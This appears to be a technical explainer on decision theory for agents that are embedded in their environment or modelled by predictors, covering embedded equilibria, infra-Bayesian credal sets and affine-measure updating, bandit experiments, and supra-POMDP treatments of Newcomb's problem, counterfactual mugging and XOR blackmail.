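Suppose such an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. It considers two universes equally likely. In one, each player independently cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, the first universe becomes more likely, and the probability that the copy cooperates rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, this probability falls to 0.18.

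| How the agent evaluates its action | Expected reward for cooperating | Expected reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| It treats the action as evidence about the universe | 2.46 | 1.54 |
| It ignores this evidence | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The embedded agent cooperates, as evidential decision theory recommends. An agent that updates only on observations, as in causal decision theory, defects.

Meulemans and colleagues use a prior that produces correlations of this kind without having them built in by hand. It gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe is shorter to describe when its agents are similar. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing it and an unrelated program of the same length takes about 2,000 bits, but describing it and an exact copy takes little more than 1,000. The prior halves with each additional bit, so the pair of copies gets nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰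 times as much weight as any particular unrelated pair.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs about the universe. These include its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. The result depends on two assumptions about the agent's hypotheses:

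- They must contain a grain of truth, which now means that they cover the true universe, including the agent itself.
- They must give a positive probability to every history and every action, because a prediction given an action with probability zero is undefined. A hypothesis under which everything is uniformly random is enough to ensure this.

The agent's beliefs in such an equilibrium can still be wrong about actions it does not take. Suppose two agents have always cooperated, and one considers defecting. It has never seen what follows defection, so its prediction depends on its prior. Let s be the probability it assigns to the other agent defecting in the same round if it defects. Defecting then has an expected reward of s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 3s in that round, which is less than the 3 for cooperating if s is above ⅓. An agent with this belief keeps cooperating and never tests it, even if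 the belief is false because the other agent would have cooperated regardless. Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium based on the true similarities between the agents, but convergence to it requires further conditions.

An agent that predicts actions and observations together can still lack a grain of truth. According to Meulemans and colleagues, Wyeth and Hutter studied Joint AIXI, which makes such predictions but is too complex to be among its own hypotheses, and showed that it fails to learn certain sequences. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem by extending reflective oracles to universes. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which can consistently predict universes whose agents use it as their predictor.

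Embedded agents can one-box in Newcomb's problem if they treat their action as evidence about the prediction. In a single round of counterfactual mugging, however, they still refuse to pay because, like other evidential agents, they have already updated on the result of the coin toss. Meulemans and colleagues mention two decision theories that come closer to evaluating whole policies from before the toss, policy-evidential and functional decision theory, but leave them out because they are hard to formalise for sequential decisions.

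## Hypotheses that are sets of probability distributions

Reflective oracles let an agent's hypotheses include environments that contain other agents like itself, but only if all of them share the same oracle. Infra-Bayesianism instead drops the requirement that some hypothesis describe the environment completely. A hypothesis can specify only part of the environment's behaviour, and the agent plans for the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

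In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy described predictors as a special case of non-realizability, which means that the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses. She reasoned that an agent can't predict whatever is predicting it.

Suppose an environment produces an endless sequence of bits. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complex for the agent to model. A Bayesian hypothesis must give a probability to every bit, so it might treat the odd ones as tosses of a fair coin. An agent with only this hypothesis would pay 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next odd bit is 1, since it expects to gain 0.10. If the odd bits are all 0, the agent keeps buying tickets and loses 0.40 on each. An agent with a richer prior would detect this pattern, but the process may be more complex than any hypothesis the agent can compute.

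An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions under which the even bits are 0. An agent with this hypothesis bets that the even bits are 0 and declines every bet on the odd bits.

### Credal sets and worst cases

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. For a lever that pays either 1 or nothing, a distribution is determined by the probability that the lever pays 1, so a credal set is an interval, such as all probabilities from 0.3 to 0.45.

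The worst-case expectation of a reward r under a credal set M is

min over μ ∈ M of E_μ[r].

For the lever, the minimum expected reward is 0.3. If the agent counts losses instead of rewards, the worst case is the maximum expected loss. When the loss is 1 minus the reward, this maximum is 0.7, and the same distribution produces it.

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy compares this rule to playing against an adversary who selects a distribution from the set, not an outcome. So the lever's worst-case expected reward is 0.3, even though it might give no reward in any given round.

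Adding mixtures of a set's distributions to the set never changes the worst-case expected reward, because the expected reward under a mixture lies between the expected rewards under its components. Requiring the sets to be convex therefore does not affect the agent's decisions.

The reason to plan this way is that it provides a guarantee without requiring probabilities for the distributions in the set. According to *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021), an agent without such probabilities can get a meaningful guarantee only by assuming that an adversary chooses the distribution.

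### Averaging and ambiguity

An agent can combine several hypotheses by giving each a prior weight and averaging their worst-case expectations, or by taking the worst case over all of them without assigning weights. Uncertainty without probabilities is often called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

For example, suppose lever 1 always pays 0.5, and lever 2 pays 1 with a probability of at least 0.6 under hypothesis A and at least 0.2 under hypothesis B. If the agent gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, averaging the worst cases gives lever 2 a value of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, so the agent chooses it. If the agent instead has Knightian uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, lever 2 is worth only 0.2, and the agent chooses lever 1.

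The difference is greater for a hypothesis under which the agent might get nothing, whichever lever it pulls. If the agent gives this hypothesis a weight of 0.1 and scales down the other weights, the averages fall to 0.468 for lever 2 and 0.45 for lever 1. Lever 2 is still better, so the hypothesis doesn't affect the decision. But if the agent includes it in the Knightian uncertainty, both levers are worth 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

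An infra-Bayesian agent normally uses a prior over hypotheses and Knightian uncertainty within each one. As Kosoy explains on AXRP, the agent can then learn that the environment belongs to one of its sets and exploit the regularities the set describes.

### Why updating every distribution fails

Suppose an urn contains 90 balls, 30 red and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Daniel Ellsberg introduced this kind of urn in 1961, and *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* uses the same numbers with different colours. Let x be the probability of drawing a black ball. The credal set contains one distribution for each x from 0 to 2/3, which assigns probability 1/3 to red, x to black and 2/3 − x to yellow. Each bet names one or more colours and pays 1 if the drawn ball has one of them.

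| Bet | Probability of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | x | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − x | 1/3 |

The agent would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, describe these preferences as typical of people. No single probability distribution can produce both, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires it to be less likely.

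Now someone draws a ball and tells the agent that it is not yellow. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, which economists call full Bayesian updating. The probability of black becomes x ÷ (1/3 + x), which ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1. Black-or-yellow can now win only if the ball is black, so its worst-case probability of winning is 0. Red-or-yellow can win only if the ball is red, which has a worst-case probability of 1/3, so the agent now prefers red-or-yellow, reversing its earlier preference.

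This violates dynamic consistency, the requirement that the best plan before an observation remains the best after it. Suppose the agent starts with black-or-yellow and switches to red-or-yellow on hearing that the ball is not yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent keeps its original bet and wins. Otherwise it switches and wins only if the ball is red. This is equivalent to betting on red-or-yellow from the start, which lowers its guaranteed probability of winning from 2/3 to 1/3.

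The reversal occurs because the update ignores the yellow branch, which had offset the uncertainty about black. Under a distribution with few black balls, black-or-yellow rarely wins on black but often wins on yellow, and the two probabilities always add up to 2/3. Once the agent ignores the yellow branch, it considers only the low probability of winning on black. Kosoy cites counterfactual mugging as another example, because an agent that ignores the tails branch after heads refuses to pay.

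### Other ways to update

With a single distribution, Bayes' rule avoids the problem. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews the standard theorem that an agent with a single prior is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For credal sets, *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) cites Epstein and Schneider's theorem that worst-case preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular. A rectangular set contains every combination of its probabilities for the observation and its conditional distributions after it.

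The urn's set is not rectangular. The probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red given "not yellow", but one rises as the other falls. A rectangular set would have to include the case where both are 1, which means every ball is red. Black-or-yellow would then have a worst case of 0 even before the draw, and the agent would prefer red-or-yellow throughout. This would make the agent consistent, but only by discarding its knowledge that 30 of the 90 balls are red.

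Full Bayesian updating also does not show which distributions are more credible. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2021) gives the example of an investor who asks three experts for the probability that the economy will not grow. They answer 5/12, 10/12 and 11/12. If the economy then turns out not to be growing, full Bayesian updating treats all three experts as equally credible. Maximum likelihood updating, the main alternative, keeps only the third expert and discards the second, whose forecast was almost as good.

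Kovach proposes a compromise in which the agent keeps every distribution that gave the observation at least ρ times the highest probability any distribution gave it. Setting ρ = 0 gives full Bayesian updating, and ρ = 1 gives maximum likelihood updating. In the urn, after "not yellow", the agent prefers a win on red if ρ is below 1/2 and a win on black if ρ is above 1/2. At ρ = 1/2, both wins have a worst-case probability of 1/3. So no value of ρ preserves both of the agent's original preferences.

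Kovach argues that such reversals are reasonable because an observation can be evidence about which distribution is right. However, when the agent made its plan, it already knew that it might learn "not yellow" and which distributions made this likely, and it still preferred black-or-yellow.

The conflict arises whichever rule the agent uses. Once the agent learns "not yellow", the choice between red and black is the same as the choice between red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow, because in both, one option wins on red and the other on black. To keep its original preferences, the agent must choose red in one case and black in the other. This violates consequentialism, the principle that a decision should depend only on what can still happen.

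*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020) notes that agents who dislike unknown probabilities generally must give up one of these principles. In an experiment with a similar urn, most participants who were indifferent to unknown probabilities satisfied both principles, while most of those who disliked them violated at least one.

Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism. Their update rules apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, selected according to the options and the agent's earlier choice. In the urn, an agent that had chosen black-or-yellow would keep only distributions under which black is at least as likely as red, while one that had chosen red over black would keep only those under which red is at least as likely as black.

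### Affine measures and the infra-Bayesian update

The infra-Bayesian update also gives up consequentialism, but it keeps all the distributions and attaches two numbers to each. An affine measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ ≥ 0 is a scale and b ≥ 0 is an offset. Its value for a reward function f is

λ · E_μ[f] + b.

An agent evaluates a set of affine measures by taking the lowest value among the measures in the set. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

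Let L be 1 for histories that are compatible with an observation and 0 for all others, and let g be the reward under the agent's plan. Aryal and colleagues write the update as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ · E_μ[(1 − L) · g]).

The first part of the new pair keeps only the histories that are still possible, without rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. The offset grows by the expected reward from the branches that the observation rules out.

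In the urn example, both bets that include yellow pay 1 if the ball is yellow. After the observation "not yellow", the measure for a given x therefore has total weight 1/3 + x and offset 2/3 − x. The table shows three possible compositions.

| Black balls | Remaining weight | Offset | Value of black-or-yellow | Value of red-or-yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 |
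| 30 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 |

The worst case is again 2/3 for black-or-yellow and 1/3 for red-or-yellow, so the reversal disappears. If the agent chooses between red alone and black alone, yellow pays nothing and the offset is 0 for every composition. The worst case is then 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent still prefers red.

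The same argument works for any observation. Suppose the agent can still earn a reward f on the remaining branch. The updated measure's value is

λ · E_μ[L · f] + b + λ · E_μ[(1 − L) · g].

This is the value, under the original measure, of the plan of earning f if the observation occurs and g otherwise. The minimum over the set is therefore unchanged, and the agent ranks its remaining options as it did when it made the plan.

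Both the scale and the offset are necessary. The scale records how likely each distribution made the observation. If a distribution gave it a probability of 0.01, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the remaining decision can change the value of that measure by at most 0.01. But scaling alone would not prevent the reversal in the urn. Without the offsets, black-or-yellow would be worth x and red-or-yellow 1/3, so red-or-yellow would again have the better worst case.

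After the update, the agent rescales all values so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't change how it ranks its options. If the set contains a single distribution, the rescaling removes the offset and divides by the probability of the observation, which gives Bayes' rule.

The order of observations doesn't matter either, because two updates in a row, before rescaling, keep only the histories compatible with both observations and add the value of all the others to the offset. Under Kovach's rule, however, early information can have a lasting influence, because discarded distributions do not return.

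The disadvantage is that the agent must know what it would have earned in branches that did not occur. As adamShimi points out, the update lets an agent make its decisions one at a time and still follow its best initial plan, but it doesn't provide a way to compute the value of those branches. That value depends on the reward function and on what the agent planned to do in them, so the agent can't update its beliefs without referring to its goals.

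### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first proof-of-concept reinforcement learning agent that uses these updates. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent has a finite list of candidate policies, including randomized ones. In each round, it computes every candidate's worst-case value, picks the policy with the best one, draws an action from that policy and updates its set of affine measures.

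The agent only has to store a set's corners, even if the set contains infinitely many measures. In the urn, every bet's value changes linearly with x, so the lowest value occurs with either 0 or 60 black balls. The update is also linear and creates no new corners. The number of corners can grow when the agent averages over hypotheses, because it has to combine one corner from each. Ten hypotheses with two corners each may produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

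The first experiment checked the program. With a single affine measure, the worst case plays no role, so the agent should behave like a Bayesian agent. In four two-armed bandits, its regret and action probabilities exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent when both used the same random seeds.

The second experiment used a bandit whose arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities that can change in every round. The agents know only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It can lose at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, whereas an agent that always pulls arm 1 can lose up to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

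This comparison is weak evidence against Bayesian methods. The rival agents had priors concentrated on a single corner of the allowed region, such as 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have led to arm 2, since its average payoff would be 0.6, compared with 0.5 for arm 1. They also note that the infra-Bayesian agent does not learn here. It would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 had paid more for a long time, because its hypothesis allows the probabilities to change at any moment.

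### The trap bandit

The infra-Bayesian agent does learn in the trap bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe with a reward of −1,000. The agent assigns equal prior probabilities to the two arrangements of the arms, but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky.

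Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that gave a risky world a prior probability of either 0.99 or 0.01. Some of these agents were greedy and others used Thompson sampling. They measured regret against the best policy for someone who knows which world they are in.

| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
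| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian.

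The numbers fit runs of about 100 rounds and a catastrophe probability of 1 per cent per pull. In a risky world, the trapped arm then has an average reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 below the other arm, so a regret of 9.6 corresponds to pulling the trapped arm once. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. In a typical run, the agent therefore learns which arm gives a reward more often and then avoids that arm.

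This caution is an advantage only over a Bayesian whose prior gives risky worlds too little probability. Suppose an agent knows which arm pays more often and assigns probability a to the world being risky. That arm's expected reward is 0.7 − 10a and the other's is 0.3, so a greedy Bayesian also avoids it whenever a is above 0.04. The prior of 0.01 is below this threshold. A Bayesian that considered safe and risky worlds equally likely would act as cautiously as the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment therefore shows that Knightian uncertainty protects against a badly overconfident prior, but not that it improves on a moderate one.

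Aryal and colleagues note that their regret bounds remain linear. In a safe world, an agent that keeps pulling the worse arm loses 0.4 per round however long it plays. The agent's maximin regret would be lower because that measure counts only the reward that the hypothesis guarantees.

### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, again with 10 or nothing in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor with accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability

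q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

At α = 0.5, the predictor guesses at random. The value of the policy is

10q + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p.

This increases with p when 20α is greater than 11, so the threshold is α = 0.55, the same as for an agent that can't randomise. Above the threshold, always one-boxing is best. Below it, always two-boxing is best, and at the threshold every policy earns 5.5. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy on both sides of the threshold.

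Aryal and colleagues present this as an advantage over causal decision theory, which recommends two-boxing however accurate the predictor is. However, the agent receives the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy as part of its model, so it has nothing to learn. Each candidate policy also has a single known expected reward, so considering the worst case doesn't change how the agent ranks them. An ordinary agent that computed the expected reward of the same policies would make the same choices.

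## Representing a predictor as an adversary that guesses the policy

Aryal and colleagues' agent could solve Newcomb's problem because its model gave the payoff of every policy. A POMDP has no component that lists these payoffs, and storing the prediction in its hidden state does not help, because the initial state can't depend on the policy.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the prediction open instead of giving it a probability. An agent that plans for the worst case then acts as if an adversary had chosen the prediction. On AXRP, Kosoy claimed that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar paradoxes. Solving them this way requires making the adversary predict correctly.

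### The Nirvana trick

Kosoy's earlier version is a game against an imaginary opponent called Murphy, after Murphy's law. Wherever the original problem contains a prediction, Murphy makes a guess that the agent can't see. If the agent reaches the situation Murphy guessed about and doesn't act as guessed, it receives an infinite or very large reward. Otherwise, the game continues as if the guess were the prediction.

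Kosoy's example is repeated counterfactual mugging with a prize of 1 and a payment of 0.1. Each round has four steps:

1. Murphy guesses "pay" or "refuse".
2. A fair coin lands heads or tails.
3. After tails, the agent receives 1 if the guess was "pay" and nothing if it was "refuse". Nothing tests the guess.
4. After heads, the agent pays 0.1 or refuses. If this contradicts the guess, it also receives a bonus of 2.

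The table shows the agent's average reward per round.

| | Murphy guesses "pay" | Murphy guesses "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Agent refuses | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both policies do worst when Murphy guesses correctly. Their worst-case values therefore equal their values against a perfect predictor, so the agent pays.

Without the bonus, Murphy would guess "refuse" whatever the agent did. In the worst case, paying would then yield −0.05 and refusing would yield 0, so the agent would refuse. With a bonus of b, an agent that pays gets (b − 0.1)/2 on average when Murphy guesses "refuse". Paying is therefore better than refusing once b exceeds 0.1, but its worst case reaches the correct value of 0.45 only when b is at least 1.

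*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* defines this idea in general terms. Nirvana is an observation that may occur at any time, counts as infinite reward and ends the history. For each possible policy, one environment has that policy written into it, and the agent observes Nirvana if it ever deviates from that policy. The hypothesis is the set of all these environments.

An agent that expected infinite reward might neglect everything else to pursue it. The definition prevents this by requiring that, for every policy, Murphy can choose some environment in which Nirvana never occurs. The worst-case reward is then always finite, so the agent never plans on reaching Nirvana.

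For games that never end, a further condition ensures that a best policy exists. Changes to what the policy does in the distant future must have only a small effect on the present. In repeated Newcomb's problem, for example, this allows a predictor that fills the box only if the agent would one-box in the next 100 rounds, but not one that fills it only if the agent would one-box forever.

A finite alternative to Nirvana is to give the agent the maximum reward at every later step. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* describes this as mathematically cleaner but sometimes too weak, because Murphy's gain from a wrong guess may exceed the expected loss from exposure. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging lands heads only once in 1,000 tosses, and exposing a wrong guess earns the agent 10,000 dollars, the same as the prize. If Murphy guesses "refuse", an agent that would pay can expect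 only 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 dollars in a single round. Against a perfect predictor, the same agent would expect about 9,990 dollars. An infinite reward would rule out the wrong guess however rare heads was.

### Random choices and imperfect predictors

The trick assumes that Murphy foresees the result whenever the agent randomises. Otherwise, the agent could exploit the bonus. In Kosoy's example, an agent that pays with probability 0.75 would get an average of 0.7125 whichever guess Murphy made, which is more than the 0.45 for always paying. But this average includes bonuses for wrong predictions, which a real predictor that foresees every choice would never make.

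If the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities, a single action can't show that its prediction was wrong. Kosoy's solution for Newcomb's problem is to imagine a gambler who bets against the predictor. Let p be the probability that the predictor assigns to one-boxing in a given round. The gambler wins 1/p − 1 dollars if the agent one-boxes and loses 1 dollar if it two-boxes. When p is correct, the gambler's expected gain is

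p(1/p − 1) − (1 − p) = 0.

The agent then considers a series of hypotheses. Hypothesis n states that the gambler's total winnings always stay below n dollars.

Suppose the agent always one-boxes, and the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with probability p. In each round, the agent's expected reward is 10(1 − p) below the full 10, and this shortfall is at most ten times what the gambler wins. Under hypothesis n, the total shortfall is therefore below 10n, however long the game lasts, and the average reward tends to 10. To keep the gambler's winnings low, the predictor has to become confident that the agent will one-box.

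Predictors that make mistakes are easier to include. Murphy still has to guess correctly, but random noise sometimes flips the guess before it determines the payoff. The agent receives the ordinary payoff when the noise causes a mistake, and the special reward only when its action contradicts the original guess.

### Distributions with missing mass

A more recent version uses missing probability instead of Nirvana. It measures outcomes by losses between 0 and 1, so the worst case is now the highest expected loss, which the agent tries to minimize.

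A contribution on a finite set X is a function θ that assigns each element a number between 0 and 1, with a total of at most 1. If the total is 1, θ is an ordinary probability distribution. If it is less, one can interpret the missing mass as the probability of a logical contradiction. The expected loss under θ is

E_θ[L] = Σₓ θ(x) L(x),

so missing mass adds no loss. For example, if θ assigns 0.5 to an outcome with a loss of 0.8 and nothing to any other outcome, the expected loss is 0.4.

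A supracontribution Θ is a set of contributions with four properties:

- it contains the zero contribution, which has no mass at all;
- it is closed;
- it is convex;
- if it contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one, meaning every contribution that assigns no more to any element.

The expected loss under a supracontribution is the maximum of E_θ[L] over all θ in Θ. The smaller contributions never affect this maximum because losses can't be negative. Including them puts the sets into a standard form.

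Suppose X has two elements, and Θ contains the distribution (0.6, 0.4) and every smaller contribution. With losses of 1 and 0.5, the expected loss is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. One can also read Θ as a fuzzy set of distributions. A distribution's degree of membership is then the largest factor by which one can multiply it and stay within Θ. The distribution (0.5, 0.5) has membership 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the most Θ allows for the second element. Adding all the smaller contributions to a credal set makes it a supracontribution.

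If reward is 1 minus loss, a contribution with total mass λ has the same value as an affine measure with scale λ and offset 1 − λ. Missing mass therefore works like a guaranteed reward of 1.

### Supra-POMDPs and copolicies

A fuzzy supra-POMDP has states, actions and observations, like an ordinary POMDP. It also has:

- an initial supracontribution Θ₀ over the states;
- a transition rule T that gives a supracontribution T(s, a) over the next state for each state s and action a;
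- a map B that gives the observation for each state.

A copolicy is a strategy for the adversary. The adversary first selects a contribution from Θ₀, then selects one from T(s, a) after each action. The available choices depend only on the current state and action, but the adversary's selection can depend on the whole history of states and actions.

A policy and a copolicy together determine a contribution over histories, and the policy's loss is the highest expected loss that any copolicy can cause. Each policy has its own maximum, so the adversary's best guess can depend on the policy even though the model's transition rule does not.

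### Building the model for a Newcombian problem

Let ν be a Newcombian problem, which gives a distribution over the next observation for each policy and sequence of past observations. In the corresponding supra-POMDP, each state consists of a guessed policy g and the observations so far in the current episode. The model works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, there are no observations yet and the guess may be any policy. The initial supracontribution allows every distribution over guesses.
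2. If the agent's action agrees with g, the guess stays the same and the next observation follows the distribution that ν gives for g.
3. If the action disagrees with g, the transition rule returns only the zero contribution, so all the mass on that path disappears.
4. At the end of the episode, the observations are cleared and the adversary may make a new guess.

The agent sees only the latest observation, not the guess.

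This model satisfies the Markov property because ν receives the guessed policy from the state, not the agent's actual policy. In a POMDP, the prize after tails has the same probability for every policy. In this model, the adversary can set that probability to 0 or 1, and the threat of lost mass gives it a reason to match the agent's policy.

The number of states grows as quickly as the number of policies. With two actions, two observations and a horizon of three, there are 128 possible guesses and 15 sequences of up to three observations, which makes 1,920 states. The list of guesses soon becomes unmanageable as the horizon grows, so the construction shows that a state-based hypothesis exists, but not that an agent can compute with it.

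In Newcomb's problem, the simplest case, the agent's only action reveals its whole policy, so a wrong guess always loses all the mass. If receiving a million dollars has a loss of 0 and receiving a thousand has a loss of 1, the worst-case loss is 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. The model is then equivalent to the two-armed bandit that represents Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor.

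### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a wrong guess loses mass only if the coin lands heads. To express the outcomes as losses, let q be the change in the agent's money and set

L = 1 − (q + 100)/10,100.

Receiving 10,000 dollars then has a loss of 0, receiving nothing has a loss of about 0.990, and paying 100 dollars has a loss of 1. The table shows the expected loss for each combination of policy and guess, with the heads branch first.

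| | Guess "pay" | Guess "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 | 0 + ½ × 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Agent refuses | 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 | ½ × 0.990 + ½ × 0.990 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

Suppose the agent pays and the adversary guesses "refuse". After tails, the agent gets no prize. After heads, its payment contradicts the guess, so the heads half of the mass disappears and adds no loss. The total loss is 0.495, slightly below the 0.5 that the adversary can cause by guessing correctly. If the agent refuses, the correct guess is again the worst for the agent and causes a loss of 0.990.

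Paying therefore has the lower worst-case loss. In dollars, the worst case is 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, the same as in the original problem.

A wrong guess hurts the adversary only slightly in a single episode, reducing the loss from 0.5 to 0.495, but it hurts more when the problem repeats, because lost mass never returns. Suppose the agent pays in both of two episodes. If the adversary guesses correctly each time, the average loss is 0.5 per episode. If it guesses "refuse" in the first episode and "pay" in the second, the first contributes 0.495. Only half the mass then remains, so the second contributes 0.25, and the average falls to about 0.37.

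### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1 per cent chance of a termite infestation that would cause a million dollars of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner perfectly. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for 1,000 dollars only if exactly one of two statements is true:

- there are no termites, and the owner will pay;
- there are termites, and the owner will not pay.

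An owner who would pay therefore receives the letter whenever there are no termites, and one who would refuse receives it whenever there are termites. Paying changes when the letter arrives but never prevents an infestation.

Once the letter arrives, evidential decision theory recommends paying, because an owner who pays can infer that there are no termites. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because paying does not affect the termites. Before any letter arrives, the policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 dollars, compared with 10,000 for refusing.

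In the supra-POMDP, the guess determines when the letter arrives. With a loss of 1 for a million dollars and 0.001 for a thousand, the expected losses are:

| | Guess "pay" | Guess "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner pays | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0 | 0.01099 |
| Owner refuses | 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

In each cell, the first term covers the case with a letter and the second covers the case without one. If the owner refuses and the guess is "pay", a letter arrives with probability 0.99, and the refusal removes that probability mass. The remaining 0.01 is the case with termites and no letter, which has a loss of 1. Refusing therefore has the same loss under both guesses, and that loss is lower than the worst-case loss of paying.

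### Why lost mass counts in the agent's favour

The adversary chooses the guess, so contradictions must be bad for the adversary. This is why a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome for the agent. Two other ways to treat the lost mass in counterfactual mugging show what would go wrong otherwise.

If a contradiction had a loss of 1, paying under the guess "refuse" would have an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.495 = 0.995. Refusing would still have a worst case of 0.990, so the agent would refuse. If the agent instead rescaled the remaining mass to add up to 1, as in Bayes' rule, only the tails branch would count after a wrong guess. Paying under the guess "refuse" would then have a loss of 0.990, the same as the worst case for refusing, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either policy.

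The rule also follows from the usual mathematical convention for worst cases. Removing possibilities from a set cannot raise the highest loss in it, so if none remain, the worst-case loss is by convention the lowest value on the scale, which is 0. By the same convention, a contradiction gets infinite reward when rewards have no upper limit, as in Nirvana.

An agent that planned for the best case instead of the worst would make the same choices in these problems if a contradiction counted as infinitely bad, because the most favourable guess would then be the correct one.

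One objection is that the model misdescribes Newcomb's problem by assigning an infinite reward to an agent that one-boxes when the predictor expected two-boxing. In the actual problem, that agent gets nothing. Kosoy replies that the agent should be judged by what it earns, and that in repeated problems of this kind it learns to earn as much as the best policy. The incorrect reward does no harm against a perfect predictor, which never guesses wrong, and the noise in the model accounts for the mistakes of an imperfect one.

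A related criticism is that one could cross out the cases with wrong guesses instead of making them attractive and then ignoring them. For a small table, this would give the same answer. But crossing out a case requires comparing the guess with the agent's whole policy, which a state-based model can't do. The supra-POMDP compares the guess only with the action the agent takes. This is also its main weakness, because the model can't detect a wrong guess about a situation the agent never reaches, as can happen when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent.

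### Is this evidential decision theory in disguise?

In Newcomb's problem, the model makes the same recommendation as evidential decision theory for an agent that is certain the prediction is correct. The trick could therefore look like an elaborate way to assign probability zero to wrong predictions. The other two problems show that the theories differ:

| Problem | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory | Supra-POMDP |
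|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Counterfactual mugging is the clearest case, because an evidential agent that has seen heads ignores the tails branch, even if it is certain the predictor is perfect.

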